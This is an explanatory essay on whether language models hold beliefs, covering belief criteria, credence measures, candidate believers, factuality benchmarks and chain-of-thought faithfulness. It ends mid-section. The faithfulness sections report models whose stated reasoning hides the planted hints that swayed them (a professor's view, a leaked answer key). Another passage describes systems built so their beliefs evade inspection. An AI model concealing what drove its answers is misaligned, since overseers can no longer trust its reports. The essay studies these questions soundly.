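Decision theorists usually infer people's beliefs from their choices, for example by asking whether someone would rather have a dollar if P is true or a dollar if Q is. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it isn't clear that it would care about getting it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the model, where researchers can read and change any number it computes. Researchers would look for a representation that marks a sentence as true or false, or as likely to some degree, and that helps determine what the model writes.

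Herrmann and Levinstein reject the common objection that a language model can't believe anything because it only predicts the next word. They argue that a system's goal doesn't settle how the system achieves it. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, and humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped. Herrmann and Levinstein then give four criteria for counting a tag as belief-like, and a tag can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

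Accuracy requires the tag to be mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. Donald Davidson similarly advised anyone interpreting a stranger's language to begin by assuming that the speaker is mostly right, starting with obvious matters such as whether there are chairs in the room. But on questions with settled answers, the true answers also share other properties. A tag that is right on facts about Paris and penguins may be marking what most Westerners believe, or what is easy to check online.

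Coherence requires the tag to respect logic and meaning. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same mark. Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but if the tag marks "the number is even" as true, it should mark "the number is odd" as false. But coherence doesn't rule out the rival properties, because what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent.

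Uniformity requires one method of reading the tag to work across subjects, so a method developed on cities must also work on drugs. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this criterion is partly for our convenience. If a model tracked truth one way for geography and another way for medicine, it would have beliefs in some sense, but we couldn't read off what it believed about a new subject.

The last criterion, use, requires that the tag influence the output as a belief would. In their illustration, a model is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. Researchers push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then switches from the umbrella to the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the tag. In our example, they would push the state for the ibuprofen warning towards falsity and see whether ibuprofen appears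 on the packing list. In other cases it is often harder to predict what should change, because the effect of a belief depends on the system's goals, and a true belief is as useful to a liar as to an honest speaker.

Use is the most important criterion for a belief state as defined at the start, because a tag could be accurate, coherent and uniform and still have no effect on anything. If a tag does have an effect, the other three criteria help to show that it marks truth and not something else, such as popularity. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity, have sometimes scored well on accuracy but failed when the word "not" was added.

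### Knowing, and being a source of knowledge

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) object to a quick argument that models have beliefs. The argument is that models know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowing requires believing. Hofweber and colleagues reply that this confuses the model's knowing something with our coming to know it through the model. We can learn about the world from a dictionary, and about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow doesn't know which animals went by. Likewise, a model may be a good source of information without knowing anything itself.

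Hofweber and colleagues also require a belief to have the right kind of function. If I believe that I am head chef at a French restaurant when I'm not, my belief is defective, but merely imagining it would not be a mistake. Pre-training adjusts a model's internal states only so that they help to predict text. A state that represents the world wrongly but predicts the text well is working as it should, so it isn't subject to the standard of truth that a belief must meet. They conclude that a model with pre-training alone generally has no beliefs, even if it contains a detailed and accurate picture of the world. Post-training that rewards truthful answers can change what the states are for, and so can a camera or training text selected for being true. They acknowledge the complication that human raters reward what they believe to be true.

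Unlike Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, this makes belief depend on a model's history. Suppose that two models had identical weights, one because its developers trained it for truthfulness and the other by chance. They would have the same tags and write the same packing lists with the same probabilities. So once we know how a model works now, its history doesn't help us predict what it will do. History may still matter for judging that a model has made a mistake, since calling something a mistake assumes that the model was supposed to get things right.

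### Degrees of belief

Researchers often report how confident a model is in an answer. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers usually mean these reports literally, as claims about credences that help to explain the model's behaviour. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences but think the evidence is inconclusive. Models contain information about which sentences are true, but it might belong to something other than belief. For instance, the same information would be there if a model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth. And a belief-like tag for true and false might lack the degrees that a credence has.

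Keeling and Street doubt that current techniques find models' credences, even if models have them. When someone asks a model for a percentage, the reply is one random draw from several possible answers. Asking a hundred times and counting the answers helps, but the count depends on the temperature and on which tokens can be sampled. The user chooses both settings, and a credence stored in the weights shouldn't change when the user changes them. Keeling and Street suggest sampling from the whole vocabulary at a temperature of 1, the usual value in training. This removes the distortion, but they know of no mechanism that would make the resulting frequencies match a credence.

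A third technique reads the probabilities of the next token directly. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that someone asks a model whether ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin, and the probabilities for the first word of its reply are 50% for "Yes", 10% for "Absolutely", 20% for "No", 12% for "Probably" and 8% for everything else. Taking the probability of "Yes" as the credence gives 0.5, which ignores "Absolutely". Adding up all the ways of agreeing gives 0.6, but then every irrelevant reply lowers the supposed credence. We can correct for this by dividing by the total for agreement and disagreement:

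cr(p) = a / (a + d)

Here *a* is the total probability of replies that assent to p, and *d* is the total probability of replies that dissent from it. In the example, the credence is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

Hofweber and colleagues propose this formula as an account of what credence is for a language model. Keeling and Street reject a version of it because it discards "Probably", which expresses an attitude to the question just as "Yes" does. They see no obvious way to combine the 12% probability of the word with the degree of confidence it expresses. Hofweber and colleagues leave such words out on purpose, so that one can then ask whether a model's hedges match its credence. This is a fair answer, but another of Keeling and Street's objections is harder to answer. Two wordings of the same question can produce different probabilities, and the formula doesn't specify which wording gives the model's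 credence.

Hofweber and colleagues add that their formula covers only "revealed belief", the belief that shows in a model's answers, and would fail for a model that lies. That is a large restriction. The 0.75 also summarises only how the model tends to answer one question.

Hofweber and colleagues have a good argument for why a model trained for truthfulness ought to have coherent credences, so that its credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1. Suppose its credence is 0.6 that the drug is risky and also 0.6 that it isn't. One way to score credences is to count true as 1 and false as 0, square each credence's distance from the truth, and add the squares, so that a lower score is better. This model scores 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not the drug is risky, while credences of 0.5 each would score 0.5 either way. Its credences are therefore further from the truth than they need to be,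 and we can tell this without knowing anything about the drug. The philosopher James Joyce proved a general version of this result in 1998. It gives a model reason to be coherent only if the model aims at truth, and Hofweber and colleagues think that a model with only pre-training does not.

### Propositions as measures

"The model believes that ibuprofen is risky" describes a state by means of a proposition. Robert Matthews, in *The Measure of Mind* (2007), compares such descriptions with measurement. "The soup is at 60 °C" relates the soup to a number, but the number isn't in the soup and doesn't burn your tongue. We use numbers for temperatures because relations between numbers match relations between temperatures, so that the hotter thing gets the higher number. On the measurement view, propositions index belief states in much the same way. If one proposition follows from two others,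 someone in the states indexed by those two will tend to end up in the state indexed by the conclusion, and to act accordingly. This explains how a proposition can belong to nobody and have no effects, even though we use it to pick out a state that belongs to somebody and affects what they do.

An index can have features that the thing it measures lacks. 20 is twice 10, but a day at 20 °C isn't twice as hot as a day at 10 °C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Likewise, reporting a model's state with an English sentence doesn't show that the state contains anything like an English sentence. A percentage obtained from a model may also be more finely graded than the state it measures.

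A procedure for measuring belief should work like a thermometer, whose mercury moves because of the soup's heat. The procedure's outputs must vary because the belief state varies, and not just because someone reworded the question. Different methods should agree, as a mercury thermometer and an electronic one do once we convert the units. The readings must also relate to each other as beliefs do. If they indicate that a model believes both that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin and that this user takes warfarin, the model should tend to warn him about ibuprofen even when he hasn't asked. If it doesn't, at least one reading is wrong or the states aren't working as beliefs.

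A follower of Davidson, who holds that reasons are also causes, might object that we can't first identify the state as a piece of machinery and only afterwards ask about reasons. Herrmann and Levinstein note that Davidson thought isolated "beliefs" which fit with nothing else would not be beliefs at all. On this view, a state counts as the belief that P partly because of its rational connections to other beliefs.

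The objection is right that one state can have both roles, but learning about one role doesn't tell us about the other. Davidson's own theory depends on a similar distinction, since he held that a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. In his best-known example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His belief and desire gave him a reason to let go and caused him to let go, but he didn't let go *for* that reason. So an action can fit someone's reasons perfectly without having come from them in the ordinary way.

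Davidson's followers can still claim that how a system responds to reasons is evidence about its state. Suppose the man shows the model a large trial that found no extra bleeding, and the model changes both its advice and its packing list. That suggests a single state, sensitive to evidence, lies behind both. But we would learn this from the two outputs changing together, even if the trial were worthless.

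### Candidates for the believer

If a language model's assertions reveal a belief state, it isn't obvious whose it is. Beckmann and Butlin call this the individuation problem, the problem of saying which processes and outputs belong to the same mind. The hardware is a poor candidate, because one conversation may move between data centres several times and a single chip may serve many conversations at once. The table lists the other candidates and what we would expect if each were the believer.

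| If the believer is | These answers should agree | These may differ |
|---|---|---|
| the model (the weights) | answers to the same question in every conversation | answers where the context supplies different evidence or asks for pretence |
| the instance (the weights with one conversation's text) | sincere answers throughout one conversation, unless new evidence comes in | answers in separate conversations, or before and after a switch to another model |
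| the thread (one conversation, whichever models carry it on) | sincere answers throughout one conversation, even across a switch of model | answers in separate conversations |
| the persona within one conversation | answers given while that character lasts | answers from an earlier or later character in the same conversation |
| the persona across conversations | answers from that character wherever it appears | answers from different characters, even in the same conversation |
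| no one | none in particular | any, and agreement has some other cause, such as shared training text |

David Chalmers rejects the model as the believer, even though its weights stay the same in every conversation and so are the obvious place to look for general knowledge. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he argues that a model is an abstract function, that it doesn't change during a conversation as an interlocutor would, and that its behavior varies too much between contexts to fit any one set of beliefs. A defender could explain some of that variation as acting. When the novelist's faith healer sneers at drug warnings, the model might be like an actor who doesn't believe his lines. But this explanation requires something that stays the same while the lines change, and experimenters would have to find it.

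For the instance, the main question is whether anything except the text lasts through a conversation. Jonathan Birch thinks nothing does. He holds that each step is a separate calculation, perhaps one in Vancouver and the next in Virginia, and that the lasting companion users seem to meet is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model stores intermediate results for every token, and that later steps draw on them through the attention mechanism. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the step after the first hundred tokens draws on these results through 64,000 links, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of the information these links carry resembles an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", an internal feature for "rabbit" was active before the line began, and it shaped the words leading up to the rhyme.

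The number of links is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the text and the weights together determine almost everything the links carry. When a conversation moves to a new server, the software usually recomputes the stored results from the transcript. An experiment by Beckmann and Butlin is more persuasive. They gave the open model Qwen 3 32B a conversation that had gradually drawn it into claiming to be conscious. Asked ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted only the stored results for its own earlier turns towards the ordinary assistant, leaving the text unchanged. It now called itself a "language model" all ten times. This is one model and one conversation, but it shows that the stored results can affect what comes next when the transcript stays the same.

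The instance and the thread differ only when the software switches models partway through a conversation, for example from a fast model to one that reasons at length. Chalmers favours the thread. His abstract for a Simons Foundation seminar, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes what we talk to as a virtual entity bound to a conversation's memory, and draws a parallel with the television series *Severance*, whose characters have separate memories for work and home. Beckmann and Butlin disagree because the new model can't use the old one's stored results. It has to build its own from the transcript, and if the switch comes after the words "His hunger", the plan to end on "rabbit" may be lost. They conclude that a second mind has taken over. Agreement about ibuprofen before and after a switch would be weak evidence that the same mind persists, since both models probably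 learned the same pharmacology. A better test is whether a plan that has not yet been written out survives the switch.

Chalmers credits these entities only with quasi-beliefs, a term meant to leave open whether they are real beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers must eventually say whether a quasi-belief is a belief. That may be so, but experimenters can proceed without an answer, because a quasi-belief that ibuprofen is risky would lead them to expect the same packing list as a belief would.

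### Characters as believers

In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as playing roles, with the underlying model able to produce a huge range of characters. On this view, the characters seem too numerous and fleeting to believe anything. In 2026, Marks and colleagues proposed the persona selection model, which gives a special place to one character, the helpful assistant. They proposed that a language model predicts text by working out what sort of person is writing, and that post-training shifts this guess towards the assistant.

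Beckmann and Butlin think that some characters are stable enough to be minds. They use "persona" for a lasting set of dispositions recognisable across conversations, and cite evidence that a model's internal activity tends to settle into a few regions corresponding to such personas. A model may play Charles Darwin without having a Darwin persona. Similarly, the faith healer may be only a role that the assistant is playing, in which case the relevant beliefs are still the assistant's.

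On what they call the instance-persona view, a mind lasts as long as one persona is active in one conversation, so a conversation that drifts from the assistant to something else contains two minds in succession. They raise the case of Phineas Gage, whose character changed after an iron rod went through his head. People said that he was "no longer Gage", but he kept his memories, and we normally count him as one man before and after the accident. Likewise, a new persona has access to what came earlier in the conversation, so it is strange to say that it has only just come into existence. Another difficulty is that in their experiments the persona seemed to be active only while the model was writing, not while it processed the user's messages.

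On the model-persona view, the assistant is one mind that appears in every conversation where that persona is active. This fits general knowledge, since all of its appearances draw on the same mechanisms, but it fits knowledge of particular users less well. The assistant talking to the man with the headache has read that he takes warfarin, but the assistant talking to his neighbour hasn't. If they are one mind, that mind has the information in one conversation and can't use it in the other.

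In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) locate the character in the conversation itself. They borrow Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, which is roughly a regularity that lets us describe or predict something with less information than a list of every detail. Suppose Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a servile bard in Dungeons and Dragons. Callum can predict the queen's next move from her desire for order at court, but not from Roberta's neurons. He can predict it equally well, however, from what Roberta wants and believes, including her beliefs about the queen. The two players' minds are enough to explain the game, so we don't need to suppose that the queen or the bard also has a mind.

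Keeling and Street argue that the model behind a chatbot has no coherent psychology apart from its characters. They also argue that the user doesn't simply invent the character, as Chuck does in the film *Cast Away* when he befriends a volleyball called Wilson. Two people predicting what Wilson would "say" next would have nothing to check their predictions against, whereas a chatbot's reply can prove them both wrong. So they consider the character the best candidate for having the beliefs. It can survive a switch of model if the new model carries it on faithfully, and it can change gradually as people do. A sudden jailbreak, a prompt designed to break down a model's trained behaviour, may replace it with a different character.

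Keeling and Street's argument depends on the claim that there is no player. They call the argument a plausibility case and leave open whether interpretationism is true. A model would look much more like Roberta if it kept track of what is true while its characters said otherwise, and if this record affected what the characters did. Experimenters can investigate this by giving a model a role and checking what else changes. Keeling and Street also accept that some characters are too thin to count as having beliefs. When a user types "You are a pirate", the instruction and the model's tendency to continue text explain the resulting pirate talk well enough.

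There may be no agent that believes what a model asserts. Birch allows that there might be momentary mental states within a single step of calculation, but he denies that anything lasts long enough to hold a belief through a conversation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's outputs mean anything, but they still think people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them. Even without a believer, a warning and a packing list might agree, because many training pages treat the combination of ibuprofen and warfarin in the same way. To challenge this view, an experimenter would need to find agreement that shared text doesn't explain, such as a packing list that changes when they alter the internal state behind the warning.

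Different beliefs may also have different owners, and Beckmann and Butlin are open to the possibility that language models host minds of more than one kind. A model can use the fact that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin in any conversation, but the fact that this man takes warfarin is available only in his. A safe packing list for him requires both. If the list includes ibuprofen, the model may not have known about the interaction, or the instance in his conversation may have lost track of his taking warfarin.

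## Judging what was said: truth, support and stated reasons

A pharmacist can check the model's warning about ibuprofen against the medical literature without deciding whether the weights, the instance or the persona believes it. Researchers do the same on a larger scale when they measure how accurate models' answers are.

### Truthfulness and honesty

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate two properties that the ordinary word "honest" tends to blur. A truthful system states only what is true, and an honest system states only what it believes. They call a system undeluded if it believes only what is true. For any statement S:

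Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.

Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.

Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is honest and not deluded must be truthful, but a truthful speaker need not be honest. The creationist Stella, for example, teaches evolution accurately without believing it. Evans and colleagues think a fully truthful AI system is almost guaranteed to be honest, presumably because it could hardly say only true things without knowing they were true. This assumes the system has beliefs. A drug leaflet with no errors is truthful, but it has no beliefs, so it isn't honest by this definition.

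They recommend truthfulness as the standard for AI, partly because outsiders can check it. Checking honesty would require finding out what a system believes, and a developer who wanted to evade inspection could build a system whose beliefs nobody can identify. If training rewards a system for a false statement and penalises it for saying what it doesn't believe, the system can also meet an honesty standard by coming to believe the falsehood. And where many AI systems work together, they may deceive people without any one of them being dishonest, just as a company can deceive its customers through a spokeswoman who believes what she tells them.

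Since no system can avoid every error, Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could have recognised as such. Telling the man with the headache that ibuprofen is fine with warfarin would be a negligent falsehood, whatever the system's reason for saying it. Measuring honesty requires separate evidence of belief. The MASK benchmark, for instance, compares what a model says under pressure with what it says without pressure.

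This definition of truthfulness is deliberately narrow. "Millions of people take ibuprofen without any trouble" is true, but it could lead a man on warfarin to take some. Evans and colleagues would also like AI systems to avoid misleading truths, but they think that requirement is too vague for a precise standard. A system can also meet the narrow standard by saying nothing.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

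A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, so a single verdict on the whole is of little use. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found such a mixture even within 40% of ChatGPT's sentences. Their method splits an answer into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checks every one against a chosen source. The score for an answer *y* is a simple fraction:

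f(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in y)

A model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts it answers, leaving out those it declines.

Suppose the model tells the man, "Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug. It makes blood platelets less sticky and can damage the stomach lining, so it raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin. The combination makes stomach bleeding ten times as likely. You need a prescription for ibuprofen." We can check this answer against two medical papers that discuss non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), *Shared Decision-Making for Drug-Drug Interactions* and *Adherence to Guidelines for Avoiding Drug Interactions Associated with Warfarin*.

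| Claim in the answer | What the papers report | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen is an NSAID | It is | Yes |
| It makes platelets less sticky | NSAIDs may stop platelets clumping properly | Yes |
| It can damage the stomach lining | NSAIDs damage the lining of the gut | Yes |
| It raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin | NSAIDs do | Yes |
| Stomach bleeding becomes ten times as likely | Gastrointestinal bleeding becomes nearly twice as likely | No |
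| Ibuprofen requires a prescription | Pharmacies sell it over the counter | No |

The answer scores 4/6, or 67%, but the score depends on how the answer is split into claims. The word "so" adds another claim, that the risk rises *because* of the effects on platelets and the stomach lining. The Swedish paper on guidelines supports that claim too, so counting it separately raises the score to 5/7, or 71%.

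The formula also gives every claim equal weight. A second answer might correctly call ibuprofen an NSAID, describe both of its effects, and note that pharmacies sell it over the counter, but wrongly conclude that it is safe with warfarin, an error that could put the man in hospital. That answer would still score 4/5, or 80%.

The verdicts also depend on the source. Min and colleagues define the score as support from a particular source and assume that the source doesn't contradict itself, but medical literature often does. *Drug-drug interactions and risk of bleeding among inpatients on warfarin therapy* found no statistically significant link between bleeding and any of the drug interactions observed, though it acknowledged that many other studies had found one for NSAIDs. *Comparing the Efficacy and Safety of Apixaban Versus Warfarin* cites a systematic review and meta-analysis that found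 significantly more bleeding in patients who took warfarin with an NSAID or a related drug than in those who took warfarin alone. A checker that had only the inpatient study would mark the central claim unsupported. The review is the better guide because a single study can easily miss a real effect, but someone has to decide that before the scoring starts.

To limit these problems, Min and colleagues asked models for biographies of 183 people and had human annotators check the claims against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Scores fell sharply for obscure people, with ChatGPT's dropping from 80% to 16%. Unsupported claims were not always false. In a sample of 30 from PerplexityAI, about a quarter counted as errors only because Wikipedia didn't mention something it presumably would have if true, such as an actor's donations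 to charity.

FActScore measures only the share of a model's claims that are supported, so a model can raise its score by writing less. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this in one of its four tests, which uses questions about images. Annotators list the essential facts for each question, and an automated judge passes a response only if it covers those facts and contradicts nothing. One response described a mural correctly in every essential respect but failed because it put the artist's signature in white letters inside the painting, when it is in black letters below. If we scored the ibuprofen answers this way, the risk of bleeding would be an essential fact, and the answer that calls the combination safe would fail instead of getting 80%.

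The other FACTS tests cover closed-book questions, questions with web search, and long answers based on a supplied document. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average, 68.8%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 62.1% and GPT-5 at 61.8%. Gemini 3 Pro got 83.8% with search but only 46.1% on images. The most recent figures are from March 2026, when the newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on search with 85.56% and on closed-book questions with 78.93%. Small gaps on the image test are weak evidence of a real difference, because its margins of error are about ±3.5 points and the automated judge often disagrees with human raters.

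A model with a high score has given mostly accurate answers to one kind of question, which is what a man asking about his headache cares about. But the score alone doesn't show whether the model believes its answers. An accurate leaflet would get full marks though it believes nothing, and a model with a search tool may have copied its answer from a web page. A low score doesn't count against belief either, because a system that believes many false things would also get one.

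The closed-book test comes nearest to measuring a belief state, because the model has no source in its context window to copy from. Cheng and colleagues chose questions that Wikipedia answers, since developers almost certainly include Wikipedia in the training text. Unless a correct answer is a lucky guess, it shows that the weights contain the information in a form that the question can elicit. Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use would also require the information to affect other things, such as a packing list the model writes, and the test doesn't check this.

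### A chain of thought as an argument and as a report

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Readers can judge it as an argument by checking whether its premises are true and support the conclusion. They can also judge it as a report of how the model produced the answer, and researchers call it faithful if it reflects that process.

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether people on warfarin can safely take ibuprofen, and it answers yes. The researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks they can't, and the model answers no. Its chain of thought describes ibuprofen's effects on platelets and the stomach lining and ends "I worked this out from the pharmacology alone". The argument about the drugs is sound, but the last sentence is false because the professor's opinion changed the answer.

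A model can also report its reason accurately but argue badly. Suppose the researcher tells the model that the professor considers the combination safe, and it writes "An expert says it is safe, so it is safe". If the answer changes when the researcher removes the professor's opinion from the prompt, that opinion influenced the answer, as the model reported, though the argument is poor and the conclusion is false. We need to know about drugs to assess the argument, whereas to assess the report we need to change the prompt or the model and see what happens to the answer.

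Models can help check arguments. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models, in separate conversations, to look for blatantly illogical steps in chains of thought they had written. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, flagged all 13 of its own in which people had confirmed such a step. The researchers take this as evidence that the strongest models are aware of making the errors. But Claude also flagged 40 other questions, out of 69 in all, where people had confirmed no such error, which makes the result weaker evidence that it can recognize such errors. And a model that can find a mistake when asked to look for one may not have noticed it while writing.

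### Planted hints

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. According to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023 by adding biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority or answers arranged in a pattern. These features systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their chains of thought.

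In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young, when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

Young then tested 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and the same six categories:

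- a Stanford professor favours an answer
- the model supposedly chose it in an earlier conversation
- the hinted option always comes first
- a data tag gives it as the answer key
- the automated grader expects it
- someone obtained it by breaking into the answer database

The hint always pointed to a wrong answer. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted option, which happened in 10,276 of 35,856 runs. This measure is imperfect because a model whose answer was unstable might have switched without the hint.

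Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates depend partly on the test. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of the time, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests the rate was higher because the new hints were more explicit, the judge's criterion was broader, and the model may have changed since.

Measured disclosure rates depend heavily on the method of judging. Young classified the chains of thought in two ways. One method began with a keyword search, so any reference to the professor's opinion counted as disclosure. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For the professor hint, the keyword method found disclosure in 97.3% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 53.9%. A model that writes "A professor favours B, but I'll work it out myself" and then arrives at B would pass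 the first test and probably fail the second. Evidently, models often mentioned the professor without presenting the professor's view as their reason.

All of Young's hints were misleading, so a model that followed one was arguing for a wrong answer. A correct hint is harder for a user to detect, because the resulting argument may be sound. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. So this model, at least, disclosed hints least often when its argument was most likely to be sound.

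Users often see only the final answer. In a second paper on the same runs, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the chain of thought and the answer separately for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of the cases where a model had followed the hint, these words appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4% of these cases, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 answers. These figures are rough because some of the words, such as "source" and "evaluation", could appear for other reasons. Young suspects that the difference is a side effect of training that rewards only correct answers, rather than deliberate deception.

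### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's answer results from a vast number of calculations, and any explanation in words must omit most of them. If a pharmacist explains her warning by talking about platelets, without mentioning the lecture where she learned about them, her explanation is incomplete but not false. The objection is fair, but an omission can still matter. Her customer would want to know if she gave the warning only because a rival manufacturer's salesman had suggested it.

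They first tested whether chains of thought that omit a hint affect the answer. Using three small models, they replaced each such chain with three dots. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did. Those chains of thought therefore affected some answers, although in most settings the majority stayed the same.

They also tested whether more attempts would bring the hint to light. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer in n runs and mentions the hint in c of them. The chance that at least one of k runs picked at random mentions it is:

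faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If 2 runs out of 10 mention the hint, one run chosen at random has a 20% chance of mentioning it, and the chance that at least one of five does is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. With the professor hint, Google's gemma-3-4b-it reached nearly 90% at 16 runs, while the other two models stayed below 50%. With a hint in a data tag, or black squares marking the answer, extra runs made little difference for any of the three models.

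Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that this could amount to picking out the rare faithful runs. They reply that if mentions were random, the curves for all the hints should rise similarly. But different rates of mention would explain the pattern just as well. A hint that a model mentions in 10% of runs has about an 81% chance of appearing at least once in 16, whereas one mentioned in 0.1% of runs has less than a 2% chance. We can't tell from the curves whether the hint influenced the model's answer in the runs that didn't mention it.

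Their causal test is more informative. Suppose the professor calls ibuprofen safe with warfarin, and the model writes a chain of thought that dwells on low doses and short courses, never mentions the professor, and concludes that the drug is safe. The researchers give the model the original question, without the professor, together with this chain of thought, and see how likely it now is to answer "safe". They also do the opposite, giving it the question with the professor and the reasoning it wrote before the hint. With p for the probability of the hinted answer, averaged over questions, the two effects are:

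Indirect effect = p(no hint, hinted reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

Direct effect = p(hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

In an invented example, the probability of "safe" is 10% with neither change, 50% with the hinted reasoning alone, and 30% with the hint alone. The indirect effect is then 40 percentage points and the direct effect is 20. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a positive indirect effect for all three small models on every set of questions. By contrast, the larger Qwen-3-32B had a negative indirect effect with the data tag, so the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely. The automated judge that looked for mentions of the hint had a precision of only 36%, but a missed mention matters for the causal test only if the mention itself sways the answer.

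So a chain of thought can help produce an answer even when it omits the hint that shaped it. In the invented example, the passage about low doses and short courses is a cause of the answer "safe", but it doesn't mention the professor's influence on it. However, the researchers gave the model finished text, and a one-sided case for ibuprofen might well sway a different model or a person, whoever wrote it. Such an effect can come from the content of the reasoning, so it doesn't establish that the text describes a belief the model had when it began to write.

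## How models answer questions about belief

Suppose the man with the headache writes, "I believe that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. Do I believe that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin?" The right answer is yes, because he has just said so. A model that replies "No, ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding" gives him a true and useful warning, but it answers a question about drugs instead of his question about his own belief. If models confuse whether a claim is true with whether someone believes it, a model that answers yes to "Do you believe it?" may only be asserting that the claim is true.

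### Acknowledging a false belief

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) introduced the KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation) benchmark in *Belief in the Machine* to test whether models distinguish what is true from what someone believes. In November 2025 they published results for 24 models in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The benchmark has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. One task asks whether a statement is true. Another gives the model "I believe that X", asks "Do I believe that X?", and offers the answers yes, no and undeterminable. The right answer is yes, whatever X is.

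*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a Nature Asia press release on the journal article, reports that newer models (GPT-4o and later) correctly judged true statements 91.1% of the time and false ones 91.5% of the time. But they were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true, compared with 38.6% for older models. The models corrected the false beliefs instead of acknowledging them.

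In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, one of the researchers, describes telling ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asking what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT asks for more context and explains that the 10% figure is a myth. It answers a question about Zou's belief as if it were a question about brains. On Moran's account, people may properly answer a question about their own belief by considering the facts, because that is how they settle what they think. This doesn't work for someone else's belief, since Zou could believe the myth even if the evidence against it is strong.

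The same models did much better with beliefs attributed to other people. When the prompt said "Mary believes that..." and the belief was false, the newer models lost only 1.6% in accuracy, against 15.5% for the older ones, according to Nature Asia. So the newer models can evidently tell a belief from a fact, at least when the believer isn't the user. They may do worse with users' beliefs because post-training rewards assistants for correcting users' mistakes. Zou concludes more broadly that models lack a complete or consistent picture of the user.

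The question is also odd, because people rarely state a belief and immediately ask whether they hold it. A pharmacist who heard this from a customer on warfarin might skip the literal answer and tell him to put the packet back. The best reply would acknowledge the belief and then correct it. A test that offers only yes, no and undeterminable can't show whether a model would do that in an ordinary conversation.

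### Changing the verb

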